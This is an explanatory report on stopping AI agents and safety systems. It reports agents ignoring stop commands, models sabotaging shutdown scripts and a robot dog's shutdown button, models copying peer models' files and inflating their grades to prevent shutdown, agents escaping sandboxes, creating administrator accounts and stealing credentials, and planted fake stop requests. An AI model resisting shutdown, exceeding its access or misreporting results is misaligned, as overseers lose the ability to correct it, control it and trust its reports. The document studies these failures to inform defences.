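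The Therac-25 is little evidence of how well modern safety controllers work, because one programmer wrote most of its software, AECL documented it poorly, and the first parts of IEC 61508 appeared only in 1998. Most programmable safety systems run for years without a comparable failure, and successful shutdowns seldom make the news. Triton is better evidence against modern controllers because it affected certified equipment, although the plant had left the key in the wrong position. Self-tests are good at finding broken parts, but they cannot detect a programmer's misunderstanding of the hazard, and they detect a malicious program only if it disturbs something they check.

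### Security rules for safety systems

The standards for functional safety and for security developed separately, and committees have since been linking them. IEC 61511 requires designers to carry out a security assessment and make the safety system resilient against the risks they find.

The details come mostly from IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. It divides a plant into zones, groups of equipment with the same security needs, and controls the connections between them. Safety equipment must have its own zone, physically or logically separate from the rest. If an attack makes normal operation impossible, the outputs should go to a state chosen in advance. Security measures must not interfere with a safety function, so a system must not lock an operator out of an emergency action after several wrong passwords.

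IEC 62443 also grades protection by the attacker it should withstand. Level 1 covers accidental or casual misuse. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks by people with simple tools, few resources and general skills. Levels 3 and 4 cover attackers who use sophisticated methods and know industrial systems, and those at level 4 also have extensive resources and strong motivation. A safety function can have a high safety integrity level and still rank low on this scale.

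In the EU, some of this becomes law for machinery on 20 January 2027, when Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive. The version of the directive that Apfeld and colleagues quote required only that protective devices not be easy to bypass or make ineffective. The new regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption. Connecting another device to the machine must not create a hazard. The machine must also identify its installed safety software and record evidence of any intervention in it, whether legitimate or not.

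The regulation requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties, where the risks call for it. This wording fits a hacker better than a machine's own AI controller. A separate rule requires controllers whose behaviour changes through learning to keep the machine within its defined task and space for movement. The requirements apply to machines that go on the market from that date, so older machines that don't have to meet them will remain in use for many years.

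### Attacks and AI tests on industrial networks

Recent official warnings mostly concern ordinary industrial controllers, not safety controllers. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that a group has attacked controllers in US government facilities, water systems and the energy sector since at least March 2026. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners believe the group has links to Iran. The FBI found that the intruders had taken project files and altered the data on operators' screens. False data like this can keep someone from ordering a stop. In Sweden, pro-Russian hackers tried and failed to disable a thermal power plant in the spring of 2025, according to the SANS Institute, which cites a minister's disclosure a year later.

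Attacking such equipment has usually required specialist knowledge, which the upper levels of IEC 62443 take into account. AI models may now supply some of that knowledge. The security company Frenos tested ten unnamed models on planning attacks against industrial systems, and three produced a successful plan in roughly 90 per cent of attempts. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three others, which Frenos also considered frontier models, succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. The best US model with downloadable weights succeeded in 5.2 per cent. Across 2,520 attempts, the models had to construct complete plans but not carry them out. Frenos's chief technology officer said that a more capable harness could have helped the models.

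Other tests required the models to act. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a simulation called Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026, AISI reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed it after getting stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to the industrial equipment. A month later, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version completed the attack in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model started with access to it. Ordinary networks have since become less of an obstacle, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows for a hardened company network.

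The consultancy Booz Allen went further by using physical equipment in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one case, they got from a breach at the network's edge to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen and Frenos both sell security services, so they have an interest in alarming results. AISI has no such interest, and its results support the same conclusion.

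An attacker who reaches a plant's control network may still be unable to disable the safeguards beside it. A spring-loaded relief valve opens under pressure and has no network connection, and a safety controller with its key removed is harder to alter than the controller running the process. Plants with these safeguards could still face a long interruption after disconnecting a compromised network. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a SANS survey in which only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours.

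## Do AI agents stop when they are told to?

An agent usually stops when someone tells it to, but nothing in its design forces it to. The language model behind it works from a single text, called its context, which contains the developer's instructions, the user's requests, the results of earlier tool calls and anything else the agent has read. A stop command is added to this text, and the model then produces a continuation that its training makes likely, which may be an acknowledgement, a question or the next step of the task.

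The command also has to arrive in time. The model takes in new text only when it is about to produce its next output, so a message sent during a long tool call must wait. The documentation of OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people can direct from a messaging app, describes several settings for such messages. One delivers the message after the running tools finish and before the model chooses its next action. Others hold it until the whole run ends. The "interrupt" setting aborts the run, and it is the only one that doesn't need the model's cooperation.

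### The OpenClaw email agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness had to compact the conversation, replacing older text with a shorter version to make room. By Yue's account, which Willison (2026) reprinted, her instruction to wait for approval was lost during compaction.

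Yue's screenshots show four messages sent between 6:00 and 6:03 pm. She asked what the agent was doing, then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands to delete mail. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message in which she told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes there.

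The only public evidence is Yue's own posts and screenshots, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the events as reported. The posts and screenshots don't show whether the model read her commands and carried on (a failure of compliance, in the terms Lee and colleagues use for stop signals) or the harness held the commands back until it was too late (a failure of delivery).

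OpenClaw's developers added to the stop phrases that the harness recognises without using the model. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026), for a version numbered for the day after Yue's post, list "stop openclaw", "do not do that" and equivalents in several languages. The phrase has to be the whole message, so a stop request inside a longer sentence still goes to the model as ordinary text.

### Why an agent might resist a stop

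Long before today's AI agents existed, theorists expected that such agents might resist being switched off. An agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, so one that pursues its goal competently has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody designed it to want to survive.

"The Off-Switch Game", which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, describes a case where this reason disappears. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Its goal is whatever the person wants, but it is unsure what that is. Suppose it estimates a 60 per cent chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10.

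Acting at once: (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2

Switching off: 0

Waiting for a person who always judges correctly: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

Waiting is best because the person will stop the plan exactly when it is bad. If the person judges wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so acting at once is better when *e* exceeds 0.4. A robot that estimates a 90 per cent chance that its plan is good would do better to ignore anyone who errs more than 10 per cent of the time. An agent therefore has less reason to leave the switch alone as its confidence in its plan rises or its estimate of people's reliability falls. The argument applies only to an agent whose goals match the person's.

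In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong studied systems that learn while people interrupt them. If someone switches a robot off whenever it works outdoors, the robot may learn to stay indoors or to avoid the person with the switch. They call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change the behaviour it eventually learns. Some standard learning algorithms already have this property, and others need only small changes. However, the result doesn't cover a model that infers partway through a task that being stopped would prevent it from finishing.

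The philosopher Elliott Thornley's shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. According to *The shutdown problem*, a button would be enough if it always worked and stayed within people's control. Thornley's theorem, which Thorstad (2026) explains and criticises in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is about whether an agent would leave the button in people's control.

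Suppose that someone will press the button with probability *g* if the agent leaves it alone, and that the agent can lower this probability to *f*. Write U for the value the agent places on continuing and P for the value it places on being shut down. In a simplified version that uses expected value, interfering gains the agent:

(*g* − *f*) × (U − P)

This is positive whenever U is greater than P, even slightly. If P is greater, the agent gains by causing the press instead. The agent leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two outcomes. Thornley needs weaker assumptions than expected value, but an important one is that the agent does not care about tampering with the button in itself, only about what happens afterwards.

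Thorstad rejects this assumption for cases where stopping an agent would prevent a catastrophe. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. He argues that a request to stop likewise gives an agent evidence that something is wrong, and that an agent that cares what people want will count disobedience as bad in itself. Anyone who concludes that agents would resist such a stop must also assume that they will be badly confused about what people want or indifferent to it.

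Thorstad also thinks the proposed solution makes agents give up a lot of reward. Thornley and others have trained simple game-playing agents to have no preference between short and long runs, which removes the incentive to prolong a run. Such an agent chooses at random between a short run that earns little and a long run that earns a lot. A designer can make the loss from choosing the short run as large as they like by adding rewards to the long run.

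### Maths problems and a shutdown script

How much weight a model gives to a request to stop depends on its training, so researchers have had to measure it. In the best-known test, a model solves easy maths problems in an isolated computer environment. Partway through, the model receives a message saying that asking for the next problem will trigger a shutdown. It can allow the shutdown and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown mechanism and carry on.

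*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports on more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with being shut down. The highest rate for any model and wording was 97 per cent of trials, despite an explicit instruction not to interfere, but most rates were much lower.

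The wording of the instructions had a large effect on how often models resisted shutdown. According to Thorstad's summary, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials when given no instruction about shutdown. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of trials when the message added that this applied even if the task was unfinished. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when it was told that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else.

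Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt. Nobody has explained this result, which was unexpected because models are supposed to rank the system prompt above a user's messages. It matters in practice because developers put their standing rules in the system prompt, so a company deploying an agent would naturally put its shutdown rule there.

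Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind think that ambiguous instructions account for the resistance. The model has been told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that prevents this, so it has to guess which instruction takes priority. When the researchers told three models that shutdown came first and which action would count as complying, all three complied every time. They still complied when told that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, a warning that ought to provoke a survival drive if they had one. Since the researchers clarified both the priority and the action, their result doesn't show which change had more effect.

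A one-week project published by BlueDot repeated the tests from both sides of this dispute on a small scale, using OpenAI's o4-mini. With the original instructions, the model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 per cent in the much larger original sample. With instructions in DeepMind's style, it resisted in none of 100, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

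Schlatter and colleagues accept much of this. They also think the models resist mainly to finish the task, and they deny having claimed that models have a general will to survive. But they point out that their own top-priority instruction did not eliminate resistance in every model. They also argue that anyone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes a particular behaviour, and that this is little evidence of what happens in untested situations. Their own evidence has the same limit. Palisade Research, the nonprofit that ran the tests, concedes in *Help keep AI under human control* that behavioural research mostly produces "existence proofs", demonstrations that something can happen under certain conditions.

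The evidence favours DeepMind's explanation for this environment. It is less reassuring about stop commands in general, because people give them when something unforeseen has happened, which is when instructions written in advance are most likely to be ambiguous. But as Thorstad notes, none of the models was doing anything harmful, so they had no evident reason to think that stopping mattered.

### A shutdown button on a robot dog

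Palisade Research then tested a physical button in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* It gave a language model control of a robot dog, access to the dog's camera, and the task of patrolling a room. A large red button in the room was labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", and pressing it would shut the robot down at its next action.

When the model saw someone press the button, it sometimes interfered with the software that carried out the shutdown. This prevented the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten trials, the true rate on the physical robot could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate in simulation, but not to zero.

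The button's signal passed through code that the model could change, so the button worked like a typed command even though it looked like an emergency stop. The demonstration therefore provides little evidence about hardwired stops.

### Models that protect other models

A model may also interfere with a stop meant for another model. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports on a study in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models routine jobs at a fictional AI company, such as grading another model's work or managing the files that contained that model. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody asked the models to prevent the shutdown, but all seven did so at significant rates.

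Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had previously worked well with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's files to another server in up to 97 per cent of trials. Some models inflated a weak model's grades to keep it above the shutdown threshold, and graded more honestly when they believed people were watching. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that would lead to a shutdown and called them unethical.

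In March 2026, Kahn writes, a DeepMind team found that models' attempts to save themselves by blackmail or sabotage stemmed largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the goal. Without such language, which companies rarely use, the risk dropped to almost nothing. This explanation fits the Berkeley and Santa Cruz results less well, because that team says its prompts contained no such language. The team does not know why the models acted as they did, but the possible reasons it gives include role-play, patterns in the training data and an overgeneralised lesson about avoiding harm.

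The fictional setting may have encouraged role-play, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday behaviour. One result carried over to harnesses that companies use commercially, where Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the files. The inflated grades are perhaps the greater concern for overrides, because a company may have one model supervise others and alert staff when something goes wrong. If the supervisor hides poor results, nobody gives the stop command, even if the supervised model would have obeyed it.

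### ShutdownMod: 63,000 stop requests

These experiments use a few purpose-built scenarios, which a model may recognise as tests. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, October 2026) instead inserts stop requests into ordinary work. It takes a recording of an agent doing a task, cuts it at some point, adds a request to stop, and tests how a model continues.

The study used 50 tasks from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified, which contains real software faults to repair; Terminal-Bench 2, which contains command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, which contains recorded sessions between developers and a coding agent. Six versions of the request to stop gave different reasons, including an emergency halt by a human overseer, a production failure and a nearly exhausted budget. With seven models, 150 tasks, six versions of the request and ten cutting points per task, there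 were 63,000 tests.

A stop request might not be genuine, so the harness gave the agent instructions in advance for recognising its trusted operator by the fingerprint of a cryptographic key. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask a separate controller to check the request's signature. Biyani and colleagues counted postponing, refusing or carrying on with the task as non-compliance.

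Overall non-compliance was 0.8 per cent on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. Three models accounted for most of it. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench but 0.9 per cent on SWE-bench, so compliance on one kind of work does not guarantee compliance on another. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent in all three settings.

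Some agents checked the signature, learned that it was valid and still did not stop. These cases made up 60.8 per cent of non-compliant responses on SWE-chat (about 0.9 per cent of all tests there), 25.1 per cent on SWE-bench and 11.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench. In one case, the model Kimi K3 verified a request and then postponed the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

Unfinished work was a common reason for non-compliance elsewhere too. In about a quarter of non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the agent put its task ahead of the instruction to stop. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of a recording to 1.2 per cent near the end, partly because more agents said they had almost finished. The budget warning sometimes had the opposite of its intended effect. Kimi, for example, wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget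 ran out. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was suspicion of the request (38.6 per cent). Most of these responses came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check that could have verified the request.

Some recorded failures were apparently mistakes rather than defiance. On SWE-chat, 18.5 per cent of the classified non-compliant responses accepted the request but chose the option to postpone. On the two benchmarks, most non-compliant agents issued another command without postponing or refusing. An operator who looked only for explicit refusals would miss these failures.

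The results have two main limits. First, Biyani and colleagues recorded what each model proposed to do and blocked any task commands, so no running process stopped or kept going. Second, the benchmarks looked like tests. Two other models estimated the probability that a transcript came from an evaluation at 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, compared with 0.79 for SWE-chat and 0.81 for transcripts of real use. SWE-chat is therefore the best guide to behaviour in real use, and four of the seven models showed no non-compliance on it.

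The tests also begin when the request arrives. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score.

### Obeying false stops

Biyani and colleagues had earlier run the two benchmarks without the trusted operator or the signature check, so the request arrived as plain text. Non-compliance was much higher for most models. It was highest for the budget warning (31.1 per cent on Terminal-Bench) and lowest for the human overseer's emergency halt (3.1 per cent).

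They also hid the overseer's message in files and query results that the agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks. Anyone who can edit a file could plant such a message, so the right response here was to continue the task. The table compares each model's results on that benchmark.

| Model | Did not stop for a genuine request, with signature check | Did not stop for a genuine request, without it | Stopped for a planted request, without it |
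|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

When models can't check who sent a stop request, those that readily obey genuine requests tend to obey planted fake ones too. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored few genuine requests but also stopped for 26 of 32 planted ones. Fable 5 stopped for only one planted request but ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. The trade-off doesn't always hold, since DeepSeek V4 Pro handled both kinds fairly well, but 32 planted requests per model are too few to compare the models precisely.

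The signature check seems to have helped Fable 5, which went from 23 per cent to zero. But the harness that offered the check also told agents that stop requests might come and how to respond, and this alone may have made them more likely to stop. It is also unclear how well the check protects against false stops, because Biyani and colleagues planted requests only in runs without it.

Attackers can sabotage a robot by triggering false stops. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) finds three kinds of disruption in a simulated robot controller. The robot may freeze, which is easy to notice. It may call a human operator for no reason, and after enough false alarms the operator may start ignoring real ones. Or it may repeatedly acknowledge a message and wait, which slows the work without setting off an alarm.

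The paper tests only defences written into the robot's instructions, and these did not remove the trade-off. It suggests that voice authentication, hardware interlocks or a separate safety program might, but tests none of them.

Lee and colleagues faced the same problem in reverse, since their kill switch depends on agents obeying text from strangers. A website owner might use it to stop a malicious agent that someone else has sent to the site. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, contains 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as cybercrime and the collection of personal data. It also includes 250 harmless tasks to test whether a stop text would interrupt legitimate agents.

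The tests used four kinds of stop text, ranging from a legal notice to wording that a program had optimised to make agents stop. Some of the agents had been instructed to ignore such text, and one model had had its safety training removed by others. Some agents refuse a harmful task before they reach the stop text, so the main measure excludes those runs. For example, if an agent refuses by itself in 40 per cent of runs and the text halts it at once in another 30 per cent, the text has stopped half of the runs that reached it.

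Agents halted only some of the time, and how often they did depended heavily on the model behind them. Every stop text also halted harmless agents. Lee and colleagues therefore offer the texts as baselines for further research and don't recommend deploying them. A website that used one could turn away a shopper's assistant and still fail to halt the agent it was meant to stop, if that agent's owner had given it the right instructions.

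## Can software stop an agent that does not comply?

Software can stop an agent whether or not the model complies, because the model does nothing until the harness calls it. People can stop the harness from calling the model, end the programs the agent has started, revoke its credentials, close its network connections, or have the provider stop serving the model.

Each of these stops depends on a privilege boundary, which separates what one account on an operating system or cloud service has permission to do from what another may do. A stop works as long as the agent's account can neither change the program that performs it nor undo its effect. Palisade Research's robot dog had no such boundary, because the model could change the shutdown code.

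Suppose a company's agent has started a script on a rented server to delete old records from a customer database. The script will run for hours without needing the model again.

| Stop | What it halts at once | What it can leave running | What the boundary requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness stops calling the model | The agent's next decision | The script, and any other tool call in progress | The agent's tools can't edit the harness or its settings |
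| The operating system ends a process | Whichever process the administrator names | Processes on other machines | The agent has no administrator rights on the machine |
| Someone revokes a credential | New logins to the database | The script, if it has already logged in | The agent can't issue or restore credentials |
| Someone closes the network | Traffic through the closed connection | The script, if the database is on the same side | The agent can't change the firewall |
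| The provider stops serving the model | All calls to the model through that provider | The script, and a harness that can switch to another model | The agent can't reach the provider's controls, and nobody else has a copy of the model |

Stopping the harness or the model ends the agent's planning, but the script keeps deleting customer records until someone ends its process or cuts off its access to the database.

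### Polite and forced termination

Linux and similar operating systems have two main signals for ending a process, and the language model plays no part in handling either. SIGTERM requests that the process exit. The programmer decides how the process responds, so it may save its work and close, or it may ignore the signal. SIGKILL forces the process to end. The kernel, the core of the operating system, removes the process without running any of the process's own code, so the process cannot catch, delay or ignore the signal. A process that is waiting for a disk or other device may linger until the wait ends.

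Administrators normally try the polite signal first, because a forced stop can leave work half done. The script in the example might have deleted a customer's address but not the orders that refer to it. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, sends the polite signal, waits 30 seconds by default, and then forces the process to end. If an operator suspects that an agent is working against them, letting it act for another 30 seconds may be a bigger risk than damaging a file by forcing it to stop immediately.

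A forced signal ends only the processes it is sent to. Programs the agent started separately may keep running, and many servers run a supervisor that restarts anything that crashes, which can bring the agent back within seconds. Containers help with the first problem by grouping an agent's processes so that an administrator can end them together. A virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, has a stronger boundary. An administrator can switch it off from outside, even if the agent has full rights inside.

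The boundary disappears if the harness and the agent's tools run under the same account, since the tools can then normally end the harness's processes and edit its files. This is common on personal computers, where people install an agent under their own login.

### Credentials and network access

An operator can cut an agent off from a service by revoking its credential, without finding the machine the agent runs on. Revocation takes effect when the service next checks the credential, which may not be soon. Many databases check only at login. Some online services accept signed tokens until they expire, without consulting the issuer, so a one-hour token may work for up to an hour after the account is revoked. Shorter token lifetimes reduce the delay, as shorter lifetimes do for chip licences. The operator can also revoke only the credentials it knows about.

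The effect of closing the network depends on where the model runs. Most companies use a model on a provider's servers, so cutting off the agent's machine also cuts the agent off from its model. If the model runs behind the same firewall as the agent, the agent can keep working. It can't send anything out, but it can still alter or delete whatever it can reach.

A network boundary includes every shared internal service that has its own outside connection. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that banning direct internet access was not enough where agents could reach such services.

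Sometimes the boundary is missing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and a fourth case, from January 2026, came to light only in August. The cases show that an operator can wrongly believe for months that a connection is closed, a mistake that a simple attempt to reach the internet from inside would have revealed. They are not evidence about the strength of a working firewall, because no model had to defeat one.

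### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A model's provider can stop every agent that depends on the model by refusing its calls. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

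Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

No customer could keep running Fable 5 after Anthropic switched it off, because customers reached the models over the internet and had no copies of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot stop it this way, because anyone with a copy can run it on their own computers.

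The stop was much wider than the order, because a provider can only separate users by what it knows about them. It can easily switch off one model, account or key, since its systems must identify these to handle and bill each request, but those tasks don't require a user's citizenship. To confine the stop to foreign nationals, Anthropic would have had to check its users' identities beforehand, which would have been costly for the company and intrusive for the users.

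Anthropic restored access in stages and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. By then, Perez writes, Anthropic had trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the method of bypassing Fable's safeguards that had prompted the order. Anthropic had complied but disputed the reason for the order, arguing that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws. Withdrawing a product from every customer is expensive, and a company is unlikely to do it on its own initiative when the evidence of danger is uncertain.

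### Stopping the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity in the research network, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking evaluation. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

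The agents' activity knocked out an internal server on 4 July. The next day OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began rebuilding the server with tighter restrictions. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the following day agents had internet access again. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but the agents it restarted were capable of finding others. The leaders handling the incident did not yet know how much the agents were communicating with one another.

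Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an AI-assisted monitoring system that connected separate warning signs. Staff then closed the flaws the agents had used, removed their foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They did this without knowing whose agents these were or which model was behind them.

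When Hugging Face sent records of the attack to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own servers instead.

Hugging Face could remove the agents only from its own computers. They kept running at OpenAI, which did not know of the breach at Hugging Face until a week after it happened, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm on 19 July, and responders began stopping the evaluation runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and read stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

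Responders had more to shut down after ending the runs. In the first hours of 20 July, they ended other programs that the agents had set up, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. That day OpenAI also blocked the evaluation from restarting and cut the research workloads' outbound network access. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family and locked away the weights. On 29 July it found another version of the model still in use and shut it down.

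Most of the delay came before anyone tried to stop the agents. But the clean-up shows that a forced stop can miss a lot when agents have had weeks to create accounts and leave material behind. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, which used a different model, regained administrator access with material the earlier agents had left.

### A 30-minute rule

Under OpenAI's main change to its incident response, described in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The alerts come from programs that monitor the models' written reasoning and actions, and the most severe ones page someone at any hour. The company also promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

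Two further tools were still in development when OpenAI published its plans in August. One would let responders halt all evaluations of a given type across the company without having to find each run. The other would work like a dead-man's switch, ending an evaluation automatically if no staff responded to the page. OpenAI's eventual aim is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had used the incident to improve what the monitors look for, so the result is a weak test of how they would handle something new. The 30-minute rule might not have changed the decision of 27 June either. The responders had correctly identified the source as an authorised evaluation, and they might have counted the alert as a false positive. The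 rule would have helped only if staff understood that agents in an authorised test can do unauthorised things.

A faster response is possible. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data transfers during one of its hacking evaluations. Agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, which does not include the time before anyone noticed. AISI then paused its riskiest evaluations. It resumed most of its testing about two months later, after limiting internet access and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

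### How strong are the boundaries?

Software stops would fail against an agent that could give itself the permissions of the people trying to stop it. AI models are getting much better at gaining permissions they were not given. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Security specialists had reviewed the network's design, and AISI had not planted a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra.

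This matters for software stops because they rely on the same user accounts, administrator rights, credentials and firewalls as a company network. An agent that could take control of the accounts that manage a network might be able to cancel a revocation or restart a process.

The test conditions favoured the models, however. AISI had disabled the safeguards against hacking used in the public versions, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A security team might notice the intrusion and cut the agent off partway. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises the infrastructure around it. The company found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. But this reduction comes from changing what the model tends to do, and a boundary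 is needed for cases where those tendencies are bad.

Anthropic has tested whether its models tend to escape from sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running programs. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the company found Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, was less likely to escape in controlled tests.

If a model seldom tries to escape, the sandbox has fewer attempts to block, but that is not evidence that it would hold against a model that did try. If a model did escape during a test, that would not show that a stronger sandbox would fail, because the result also depends on how well the sandbox was built.

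The July incident is more direct evidence, because it happened on a working network whose sandbox OpenAI had tested beforehand. Even so, many agents shared a credential, the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the evaluation, and staff let the evaluation continue after an alert. OpenAI has since added a second, independent layer of network isolation and required virtual machines for high-risk code.

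Operators can also give a stop far fewer points of attack than a company network has. A company needs email, shared files and software updates, and an intruder can attack each of them. A server that can end agents' processes only needs to accept a few commands from a few people, and it doesn't have to accept any connections from the machines the agents use. A model's success against AISI's simulated company network therefore doesn't show that it could defeat this kind of stop.

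## What do power, network and management controls in a data centre add?

A capable agent might take over the accounts and permissions that a software stop depends on. Cutting the server's power would still work, because a processor can't run anything without electricity. But engineers design data centres to keep any single fault from cutting power to a server, and these precautions also make it harder to cut the power on purpose.

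### From the grid to the server

In a typical large data centre, electricity takes this route:

1. The utility's feed arrives at high voltage, and a transformer steps it down.
2. A transfer switch connects the building to the grid or to its own generators, which usually burn diesel.
3. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) contains batteries that take over at once if the incoming power fails.
4. Distribution units divide the UPS output into circuits, each with its own breaker.
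5. A power strip in each rack feeds the servers.

Most servers have two power supplies, each fed by a separate path (A or B) with its own UPS and distribution units. Either path can power the server alone.

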